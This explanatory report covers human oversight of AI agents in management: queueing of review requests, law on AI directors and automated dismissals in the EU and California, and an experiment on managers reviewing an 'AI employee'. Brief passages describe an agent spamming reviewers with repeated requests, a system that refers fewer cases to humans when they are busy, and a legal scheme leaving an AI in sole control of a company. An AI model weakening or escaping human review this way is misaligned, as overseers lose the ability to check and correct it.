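The director should start with the class for which delay cost multiplied by service rate is highest. This is known as the "cμ rule". Multiplying by the service rate is the same as dividing by the service time, t, so Greenberger (1965) calls it the c/t rule in *The Priority Problem*, a study of how to share a computer among its users.

Suppose that a staff request costs £60 for every hour it waits, because people are standing about until the director answers, and an AI request costs £5, because it concerns an invoice that isn't due until next week. The hourly cost for each class is its arrival rate times its average wait times its cost of delay:

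- With the AI first, the cost is (2 × 1 × £60) + (6 × 0.2 × £5) = £126 an hour.
- With people first, it is (2 × 0.1 × £60) + (6 × 0.5 × £5) = £27 an hour.

If each AI request costs £120 an hour instead, perhaps because a delivery lorry and its crew are waiting for the answer, it becomes cheaper to put the AI first. Doing so costs £264 an hour, while putting people first costs £372. Because all reviews here take the same time on average, the AI should go first when each of its requests costs more than £60 an hour. If an AI request took one minute to review and a staff request took six, that threshold would fall to £10. The rule therefore supports putting an AI agent's requests first when they are quick to answer or hold up a lot of people.

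Applying the rule requires estimates of service times and the costs of delay. Service times are easier to estimate. *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (2018) shows that, in a wide range of settings, a scheduler that starts without knowing the service rates and uses its running estimates loses only a bounded amount in total compared with one that knows them, however long it operates. The costs of delay are harder to estimate because they depend on who is waiting for the answer, and the agent or a shop manager may exaggerate them. Greenberger didn't trust users even to predict how much computer time they would need, since people tend to underestimate it.

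The rule also assumes that each hour of waiting costs as much as the last, which is wrong for a request with a deadline. Delaying a payroll approval may cost nothing until five o'clock and a great deal afterwards. A generalised version of the rule uses the cost of delay at each moment, but *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) points out that this version prioritises requests with deadlines only after the deadlines have passed. In the paper's simulations under normal traffic, serving those requests earlier cut costs substantially. The director would do better to handle payroll at three o'clock, even if delaying other requests costs more at that moment.

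### Protecting whoever is at the back

A firm may still decide to put the AI's work first, or may not know the costs well enough to choose. Several methods can keep work in the other queue from waiting indefinitely.

*Reserved capacity.* The director could keep three of her ten hourly reviews for staff and seven for the AI. If these are modelled as two separate queues, staff wait 40 minutes and the AI waits 51. Both waits are longer than the 24 minutes in a shared queue, because some of the reserved time goes unused. Reserving reviews does protect staff if the AI's requests surge.

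A better version gives any unused time to whoever is waiting. In *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage*, Nagle (1985) observed that first come, first served gives most of a network's capacity to the computers that send the most data. He proposed giving each sender a separate queue and having the switch take one item from each in turn, skipping empty queues, so that a sender gains nothing by sending more. At the garden centres, a shop manager with no other staff ahead of her would wait for the review in progress and at most one more, however many requests the agent had sent.

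Nagle also saw that a sender could get extra turns by pretending to be many senders. A firm that runs ten AI agents could cause the same problem unintentionally if each agent had its own queue. Turns should therefore go to departments or human owners rather than to individual agents.

Requests can gain priority as they wait, with one class gaining it faster than another. *Time Dependent Priority Queues* (Kleinrock and Finkelstein, 1967) gives formulas for such systems, which range from fixed priority to first come, first served. If AI requests gain priority twice as fast as staff requests, then in the first example the AI waits 21 minutes instead of 12, and staff wait 34 minutes instead of 60.

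Rising priority is a reasonable compromise when the director has time to spare, but not when she is close to her limit. Oz, Shneer and Ziedins (2020), in *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads*, studied the problem for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. They proved that under rising priority every class, including the most urgent, waits longer and longer as the load approaches capacity, while fixed priority still protects the classes at the front. With 7.5 AI requests an hour, staff who gain priority twice as fast as the AI wait 66 minutes, compared with 7 minutes under fixed priority. Oz and colleagues suggest switching to fixed priority when the load surges, or using rising priority only among the upper classes and keeping the lowest class last. For the director, that would mean putting people strictly first whenever AI requests surge.

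Capping AI requests at 6 an hour would keep the average staff wait at an hour even if the AI went first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed that load, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

But a cap on reviews does not limit what the AI does. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that refers uncertain cases to human experts. When the experts run short of time, the system accepts a higher rate of error and refers fewer cases. This shortens the queue but lets through decisions that a person would otherwise have checked. That may be sensible for a £20 purchase, but it is harder to defend for dismissing an employee.

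A firm could charge each request for the delay it causes others. With the AI first and 6 AI requests an hour, a small increase in the AI's rate adds about 1.75 hours of staff waiting per extra request, which costs £105. With people first, an extra AI request adds only a minute and a half of staff waiting, which costs £1.50. Mendelson and Whang (1990), in *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Priority Pricing for the M/M/1 Queue*, derived prices at which self-interested users choose the number of requests and the priority that are best for the system as a whole. However, the charge has to reach somebody who cares about it. An AI agent that spends its owner's budget without trying to save money would pay the charge without changing its requests.

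### How many agents one person can review

In management writing, a manager's "span of control" is the number of workers she can manage effectively. *Intelligent AI Delegation* applies the idea to human oversight of AI agents, and notes that the right number of agents per person depends on the goal, the field and how important reliability is.

The queueing model limits how many AI agents the director can handle. If each agent sends 1.5 requests an hour, four agents produce the 6 requests of the first example, and a fifth raises the total to 7.5. When she reviews people's requests first, the fifth agent increases the AI's average wait from 30 minutes to 2.4 hours. A sixth would bring in more requests than she can review. Her practical limit is therefore four or five agents. If each review took ten minutes instead of six, she could complete only six an hour, and after the two for staff she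 could keep up with just two agents.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states as a general constraint that the number of outputs needing review, multiplied by the time a proper review takes, must not exceed the reviewer time available. Training and hiring raise this limit, but the paper assumes that AI output can grow faster. If so, a firm that keeps adding agents must eventually decide which of their actions can go ahead without individual review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes letting automated rules handle low-risk, easily reversed actions and keeping human review for those that are novel, irreversible or likely to do serious harm.

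### What the model leaves out

In the model, the director checks just as carefully with fifty requests waiting as with two, but real reviewers may hurry when many requests are waiting. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, and that these patents are less likely to be valid.

Skimping can even be the rational choice. In the model of Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a reviewer gets a rough sense of how likely an AI draft is to contain an error, and checks it only if that probability is above

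θ/(κK),

where θ is the cost of the delay that an extra unit of checking causes, κ is how quickly checking removes errors, and K is the cost of an error that escapes. A longer queue raises θ, so more drafts go through unread. In one of their numerical examples, the reviewer starts by skipping drafts with less than an 11% chance of error. When risky drafts become more common, they take more time, the queue gets busier, and the threshold rises to 33%. The reviewer checks less just when there is more to find. These figures come from chosen parameters, not from watching reviewers at work.

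Errors that escape also come back as new work. Bartolucci and Vivo compare tasks that take a person an hour on average with AI-assisted tasks that average 51 minutes, most of which need only a half-hour check while a few need a long repair. Although the AI-assisted tasks are quicker on average, their queue is longer when the workload is below about 76% of the manual team's capacity, because one long repair holds up everything behind it. Above that level, the time saved matters more and the AI-assisted queue is shorter. Variability also lengthens the waits for the director. If each of her reviews took exactly six minutes, every wait in the table would be half as long, although the order of the results would not change.

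The formulas also assume that staff don't react to the priority rule. If the AI's requests go first, a shop manager can ask the agent to submit her request under its name. Suppose half the staff requests go in this way. Requests under the agent's name then wait 16 minutes, and the remaining staff requests wait 80 instead of 60, which gives those managers even more reason to do the same. Once they all do it, every request waits 24 minutes, as it did without priority, but the records credit the AI with all the work.

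Finally, the model treats the number of requests as given, although making one takes a person much more effort than it takes an AI agent. A shop manager has to stop what she is doing to write a request, and may not bother if she expects to wait an hour. An AI agent can easily repeat its request every minute until somebody answers. Nagle describes a similar problem with telephones that automatically redialled failed calls, which tied up exchanges so badly that some countries, including Brazil, banned them. If the agent behaves like those telephones, the staff queue may look short only because people have stopped asking.

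## Who may hold the office and who answers in law

The garden centres can call their AI agent an operations manager, because employers are free to invent most job titles, but they can't make it a director. Directors sit on the board that runs a company, and company law restricts who can be one.

In Delaware, where many large American companies register, section 141 of the *General Corporation Law* puts a company's business under the direction of its board and requires every board member to be a natural person, meaning a human being. Germany applies the same rule to the managing directors of private companies and to members of a public company's management and supervisory boards. German directors must also have full legal capacity, which excludes children.

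The United Kingdom is less strict, since a British company needs only one human director. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, "any legal person" may fill the other seats, including another company. A legal person can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. An AI system can do none of these, so it can't be a director even alongside humans, and any board title gives it none of a director's legal powers. But a company could take the seat and vote however its AI system recommended. Parliament passed a ban on most corporate directors in 2015, but according to *Appointing and resigning company directors*, a guide by the law firm Burness Paull, it was still not in force at the time of writing.

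Some lawyers think the stricter rule is a mistake. Stephen Bainbridge, writing on Oxford Law Blogs (2017), argued that requiring human directors stops companies from trying "board service providers", firms that would sit on a board or replace it. His proposal is about firms rather than software, but such a firm could do much of its work with AI. It would also have money and a legal identity, so shareholders could sue it if the work was bad.

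### What a board can delegate and what it must still watch

A board can leave much routine work to software, such as approving a bank's card payments or drawing up the garden centres' rota, but some decisions must stay with the directors. In Delaware the directors themselves must approve a merger agreement and declare a dividend. Members of a German supervisory board may not let anyone else do their job. Britain's model rules for companies allow directors to delegate powers to a "person or committee", which does not include software. A British board that wanted the agent to buy compost would do better to give the power to a human manager, who could then use the agent.

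Directors also rely on information they haven't checked themselves, and Delaware law protects them when they do so in good faith. Independent Sector (2016) summarises the provision as covering the company's records and information from officers, employees and experts the company chose with reasonable care. An AI agent is not legally an officer, employee or expert, but a director could argue that the agent's memo is a company record, or that the memo came from the officer who passed it on.

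Either argument would probably fail if nobody had asked any questions. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, had approved its sale at a two-hour meeting. They had heard a 20-minute talk by the chief executive but had not read the agreement. They said they had relied on his report. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they were grossly negligent, because the talk had too little substance to count as a report and they had made no real enquiries. Delaware has since let companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

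A board must still oversee a task it has properly delegated. Under the *Caremark* doctrine, named after a 1996 case, Delaware directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell sued after contaminated ice cream killed three people. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed.

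This is a low standard. Directors who have a reporting system and pay attention to it aren't liable merely because it missed something. But a board could fail to meet the standard by assuming that a good AI agent needs no supervision. If the garden centres' agent chose the suppliers of pesticides, the board would need regular reports on safety, and at least some of them should come from a source other than the agent.

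Other countries reach a similar result through different rules. After Nick Leeson's unauthorised trading destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, an English court disqualified several of its former directors and held that directors who delegate a function must still supervise it. German management boards must have a system that detects threats to the company's survival early. If a German company sues a board member for a bad decision, the board member has to prove that he took proper care.

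Replacing a senior human with an AI agent can leave fewer people to sue. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that officers, the senior executives below the board, owe a duty of oversight, as directors do. The officer sued was the company's head of human resources. If an AI agent had been doing his job, the shareholders could have sued only the people who appointed it or were supposed to supervise it.

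### A company with no people in it

The law professor Shawn Bayern has proposed a way for an AI system to get the practical benefits of legal personhood without any change in the law. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), he describes roughly these steps:

1. A person sets up a limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules.
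2. Those rules commit the company to doing whatever a particular AI system decides.
3. The person transfers the AI system, and perhaps some money, to the company.
4. The person resigns, which leaves the company without any members.

If the company survives the last step, the AI system would have sole control of a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and sue people, though the system still wouldn't be a legal person itself.

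The main question is whether the company can survive without a member. Many states base their law on a uniform act under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without one. Bayern argues that the founder can override this rule because it isn't on the act's list of rules that founders may not change. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019), doubts that courts would read the statutes in a way their drafters never intended. Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that critics were describing what they wanted the law to be, and that courts usually apply business statutes as written. Bayern's reading of the text is stronger, but a judge facing an ownerless company run by software might try hard to avoid applying it.

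Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), accepts that Bayern's method works and is alarmed by it. He argues that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and other antisocial business, because nobody in them fears prison. An AI system can also trade under a company's name without revealing that it is software. LoPucki doubts that any one government could stop this, because companies can move easily between jurisdictions, states compete for their fees, and officials often don't know who controls the companies they register.

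The scheme offers little to an ordinary firm that wants an AI manager, because the firm can already give an AI agent authority over the rota or the purchasing budget. The scheme goes further by removing the last human. People who lost money could sue the company, but they would get nothing if it had no money left, and there would be no owner to prosecute. Compulsory insurance could pay for the harm, but it would not give anyone a reason to prevent that harm.

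Legislators have mostly moved away from legal personhood for AI. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but later dropped the idea. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. Those laws might not stop Bayern's scheme, because the legal person in it is the company.

### When an AI system speaks or acts for a firm

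In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not responsible for its own chatbot. Jake Moffatt had visited Air Canada's website to book flights after the death of a grandmother in November 2022. According to the chatbot, customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket, as long as they applied within 90 days. Its reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction a few days later, but Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt turned down.

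Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims. The tribunal treated it as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue, that the airline had been careless in making it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result.

Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

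The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers answered that customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another. He awarded about C$812, including interest and fees.

The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and this was a simple claim in which the airline gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the chatbot being simple. If the garden centres' agent promised to pay a supplier within ten days, the chain would have trouble arguing that the promise was the agent's own. A firm can reduce this risk by telling people clearly, beforehand, that the agent has no power to make promises.

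Firms can also make binding contracts through software without anyone reviewing the terms. Most American states have adopted a uniform law that allows this. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading programs on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange made a handful of trades at about 250 times the market price after a technical failure. The exchange cancelled the trades and later argued that they had been a mistake. Because software can't know anything, Singapore's highest court examined what the programmer had known when writing it. The court found that the programmer had not known of any mistake that would make the contracts void, and held that the exchange had been wrong to cancel them.

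Under a 2025 California statute, people who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they weren't careless or that something else caused the harm. The responsibility gap can therefore still arise, because a court may find that nobody was at fault.

The supplier of the AI system may have to pay as well. The European Union's new product liability rules treat software as a product, so people injured by a defective system can claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness. The rules don't cover wrongful dismissal. In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a company selling software that screens job applicants could face discrimination claims as the employers' agent. The ruling let the claims proceed but didn't decide whether the software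 had discriminated.

### Automated decisions about workers in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a decision to dismiss them plainly does.

Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* sets out three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, another law permits it, or the person explicitly consents. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse their boss. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

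The word "solely" seems to offer an easy way out, which is to have a human click "approve". Two courts have made this harder.

In the SCHUFA case (2023), a German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have no way to get an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

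The same reasoning could apply to an AI manager whose recommendations a director nearly always follows. The parallel isn't exact, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas a garden-centre chain controls both its AI agent and its director. But in both cases the person with formal authority adds little to a decision a machine has already made.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal on suspicion of fraud. It said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had believed it. The appeal court found that the human involvement was not much more than a symbolic act. Uber hadn't shown that the reviewers had the knowledge to judge the cases, and it had closed the accounts without hearing the drivers' side.

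The court also ordered both companies to explain more about their software, including how Uber assigned rides and set fares and how Ola scored drivers for fraud. The companies had claimed trade secrecy, but the court gave more weight to the drivers' need to understand decisions that affected their income.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority went further and fined Uber €824,990,000. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French privacy regulator CNIL, Uber's software had temporarily suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* reports that the case covers 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints by 171 drivers in France, and that the authority says Uber has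 since changed its practices.

Uber has appealed. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent removal. It also says only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, but the case covered other years and the fraud suspensions too. The authority set the fine as a fraction of Uber's worldwide turnover.

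Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets employers automate most significant decisions, provided they tell the worker and let her appeal to a human. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

#### Guidance on what counts as human involvement

Article 22 doesn't specify how much a human has to do. Regulators have tried to clarify this in guidance. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a regulator is likely to consult it when deciding whether an employer has broken the law.

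The Dutch data protection authority (AP) began with a consultation draft. AP's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) draws on European guidelines, research, a few court decisions and the experience of the regulator's own staff. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, says that under the draft a reviewer needs real authority to overrule the system, and that rubber-stamping its decisions doesn't count. Under the final version, published in July 2025, reviewers should consider all the relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention in automated*. The Dutch government's announcement, Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), lists preventing unintended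 discrimination among the aims.

A regional director who follows this guidance would need facts missing from the agent's memo. For example, she might need to know that the cashier had arranged to leave early to collect a child.

#### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. It is stricter than Article 22 because a human must make any decision to suspend or end a worker's account or contract. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, by Human Rights Watch researchers Simet and Bacciarelli (2026).

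Platforms must also explain such decisions in writing and review them if the worker asks. The people who oversee the software need the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) lists further limits. For example, platforms may not monitor private conversations, track workers off duty or predict who will join a union.

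The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by 2 December 2026. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that 23 of the 27 member states missed the deadline. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report on the same count, names the four that met it as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Human Rights Watch had counted three in late November, without Lithuania. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers.

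Italy's government had approved its draft only in July, according to Pala (2026), *Italy publishes draft legislation implementing the EU Platform Work Directive*. Germany had not published one by late November. *Deutschland verpasst Frist*, HeadTopics' summary of a German newspaper report, says that ministries there were still negotiating the text.

The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country passes a law implementing it. The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to court. Human Rights Watch cites a €34 million fine on Germany in 2025 over a directive on whistle-blowers. In the meantime, drivers in Berlin are covered by Article 22, which applies to every employer and platform in the EU.

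The directive's ban wouldn't apply to the garden centres because they aren't a platform. National governments could extend the rules to other employers, but DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reports that Germany doesn't plan to.

#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers ordinary employers. It classes AI systems as high-risk if firms use them to hire, promote or dismiss people, to allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. An employer using such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the system.

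Under the act, the supplier must design the system so that the overseer can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The supplier must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

The employment duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The act's ban on using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

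### California's No Robo Bosses Act

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces in full, is more permissive than the description in CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*, which calls it a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

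From that date an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies on one *primarily*, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the system's output, or other evidence such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

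The employer must also give the employee a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output, and name someone to contact. On request, the employee can get a description of the data about her that the system used.

The statute doesn't define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts litigation over the term. An employer might claim that it gave the AI's recommendation only 40% of the weight and so didn't have to notify anyone. The statute makes this defence a little harder by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

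The bigger weakness is that a reviewer may check the output against the same data that produced it. If the garden centres' log wrongly shows that a cashier left early, checking the log won't reveal the error. The statute allows the reviewer to look at the till records but doesn't require it. It also doesn't specify what training she needs or how much time she must have.

The bill became weaker before it reached the governor. Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025, calling it "overly broad" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). That version would also have covered independent contractors and decisions about hiring, promotion and job assignments (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). Early drafts of the 2026 bill let workers sue for damages themselves, but legislators removed this right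 (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the final law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

Larger businesses in California will also have to follow rules from the state's privacy agency, which Newsom cited in his veto. These rules apply to significant decisions that a business makes without human involvement, and they define involvement more strictly than SB 947 does. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. A business whose reviewers do not meet this standard must warn workers in advance and usually let them opt out or appeal to a human.

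### The rules side by side

| Rule | What it covers | What a human must do | Who answers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with serious effects, in any industry | Take a real part in the decision or, under the contract and consent exceptions, step in when the worker asks | The organisation that controls the data, usually the employer or platform | Binding since 2018 |
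| Dutch guidance on Article 22 | The same decisions | Weigh all relevant factors, with authority to overrule the system | Nobody, for ignoring the guidance alone | Voluntary |
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital platforms | Decide every suspension or termination | The platform | Binding through national laws, which four states passed on time |
| AI Act | High-risk AI for hiring, managing and dismissing workers | Oversee the system, with competence, training and authority | The employer for its use, and the supplier for its design | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
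| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Corroborate the output if the employer relied on it primarily | The employer | Binding from 1 July 2027 |

### One dismissal in Sacramento and Stuttgart

A dismissal came up in the Andon Market trial, in which an AI agent ran a shop, but an invented case makes the rules easier to compare. Suppose the garden centres have opened shops in Sacramento and Stuttgart. In September 2027 the AI agent recommends dismissing a cashier in each city because its log shows that both left early on five shifts. Both have worked there for three years. The regional director reads each one-page memo and clicks "approve".

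In Sacramento, the director's click alone would probably violate SB 947, because she has relied only on the agent. She would have to corroborate the recommendation or ask somebody else to do it. If the till record shows the cashier serving customers until five o'clock, the chain may not use the agent's recommendation. If the evidence supports the log, the chain can dismiss the cashier, with the written notice.

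However, most employment in California is "at will", which means an employer can dismiss someone for any lawful reason or none. The director could therefore discard the recommendation and dismiss the cashier anyway. The statute controls how the chain uses the agent's output but gives the cashier no general right to keep her job.

In Stuttgart, Article 22 applies first. If the director routinely approves whatever the agent recommends, the cashier can cite the SCHUFA judgment to argue that the agent made the decision. The chain would struggle to show that an automated dismissal was necessary for her contract, because a person could easily have made the decision.

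Older German employment law gives her more protection. In a business of this size, an employer needs a good reason to dismiss someone who has worked there for more than six months. For misconduct like leaving early, it normally has to give a warning first. If the shop has a works council, elected by staff to represent them, the chain must give the council its reasons and hear the council's views before dismissing anyone. Otherwise, the dismissal is void. The council also has a say in whether the chain may use software that monitors staff.

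The dismissal must then be on paper with a handwritten signature. An email from the agent has no effect, and neither does the director clicking to approve it. This rule is much older than AI management, but it means that at least one authorised human must sign the dismissal, although it doesn't require her to read it.

The AI Act's employment duties wouldn't yet apply in September 2027. If the same thing happened in January 2028, the chain would also have to show that the person overseeing the agent had the training and authority to disregard it.

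In both cities the cashier's dispute is with the chain, not the agent or its supplier, and the chain can't defend itself by saying the agent decided. The consequences differ more. In Sacramento the chain risks a $500 penalty for each violation, plus any damages or court orders a public enforcer obtains. The cashier can't sue under SB 947 herself, though a separate California statute sometimes lets employees sue for labour penalties on the state's behalf. In Stuttgart she has three weeks to go to the labour court, where the chain must prove that she left early. If it can't, she keeps her job and the chain normally owes her the wages she missed.

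## Experiments on people who supervise an AI colleague

Laws that call for human review work only if the reviewer looks closely enough to find mistakes. Wiles and colleagues tested whether an AI agent's job title changes how closely managers check its work. Across all the managers in the experiment, the title had no significant effect. But among managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisation charts, those who believed an "AI employee" had written a document found fewer of its errors and held the AI more responsible for it.

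### The same drafts from three authors

The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives who worked in HR and finance at private firms and regularly reviewed documents. Of these, 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its charts, and 31% said their leaders present AI as a teammate or employee.

About a week later, in January 2026, 857 of them returned for the experiment. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. The drafts did not vary with the supposed author. The researchers told one group of managers that the drafts were their own work, produced with an AI tool. They told a second group that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee on their team, and a third that it was Alex, a human employee. In both cases, the employee reported to the manager.

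Another 44 people failed an attention check, which left 813 usable responses. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports the same number. Only 713 of the 813 people submitted reviews that the researchers could score.

None of the managers did very well. Those who thought they were checking a tool's drafts caught 41% of the errors, and about three in ten of the problems they flagged weren't errors. The table shows how the results changed when the author was an AI employee instead. The accuracy score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of her flags that were right.

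| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | Change with AI employee | Firms with agents on charts: AI tool | Change with AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 0.48 | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Errors caught | 41% | −0.4 points | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for further review at a cost | 46% | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability the manager accepted | 59% | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
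| Accountability given to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

In firms with AI agents on their organisation charts, the accuracy score fell by about 16% of its starting value. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary by BCG, the consulting firm where Wiles's co-authors work, reports that 18% fewer errors were identified. The two numbers seem to describe the same result, since the 18% probably refers to the share of errors caught, which fell by a little under a fifth. More importantly, the summary omits that the drop occurred only in this subgroup. Fortune (2026) also reported the drop as if it applied to managers in general.

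These results are from the paper's March 2026 draft. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* covers a July version, which has a new subtitle but still reports the 16% figure. HCAMag adds that only the human employee's work got careful scrutiny. But in the March draft, managers as a whole were no more accurate on Alex's documents than on the tool's.

The title also did not make managers want to give the AI more power. When asked how a firm should use an assistant like the one they had worked with, 43% of the tool group said they would let it make at least some decisions alone. The share was about the same for ALEX-3, but was 66% when the assistant was human. When the researchers asked whether to spend money on the AI system or on hiring staff, nearly nine in ten of the tool group chose the AI, and calling it an employee made no difference. However, these managers were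 unusually keen on AI, and the budget was hypothetical.

### Asking someone else to check

Almost everyone wanted a second review when it carried no penalty, so the researchers added a reward and a penalty. Managers who asked for further review gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost three if they had caught more. In firms with AI agents on their organisation charts, 50% of the tool group asked for further review, compared with about 72% of the group reviewing ALEX-3's work, a relative increase that the paper's abstract gives as 44%.

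Wiles told HCAMag that these managers were "just kind of kicking it down the road". The data can also be read more kindly. The average manager in these firms caught well under half the errors, so asking for help was often the right choice. The ALEX-3 group was about 17 points more likely than the tool group to make the choice that suited its own performance. A garden-centre director who has only skimmed a memo is better off asking a colleague to check it than signing it. But the colleague's time costs money, and the second check is useless if the colleague also assumes someone else has read the memo properly.

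### The accountability wedge

The managers then divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, their firm's leaders and the AI system. In firms with AI agents on their organisation charts, managers gave themselves roughly 9 fewer points and the AI roughly 8 more when it was labelled an employee.

This is the accountability wedge that Wiles and colleagues expected. After the shift, these managers assigned about 27 points to ALEX-3, which can't bear the consequences of a mistake. If one of the budgets turned out to be wrong, the firm would have to either hold people accountable for those 27 points or hold no one accountable for them.

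Krass quotes a manager whose organisation has an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong there, people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" The question draws attention away from whoever set Kevin up and whoever approved the work. Wiles similarly says that people who find a mistake in their spreadsheet normally think it is their own, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think Steve had made it.

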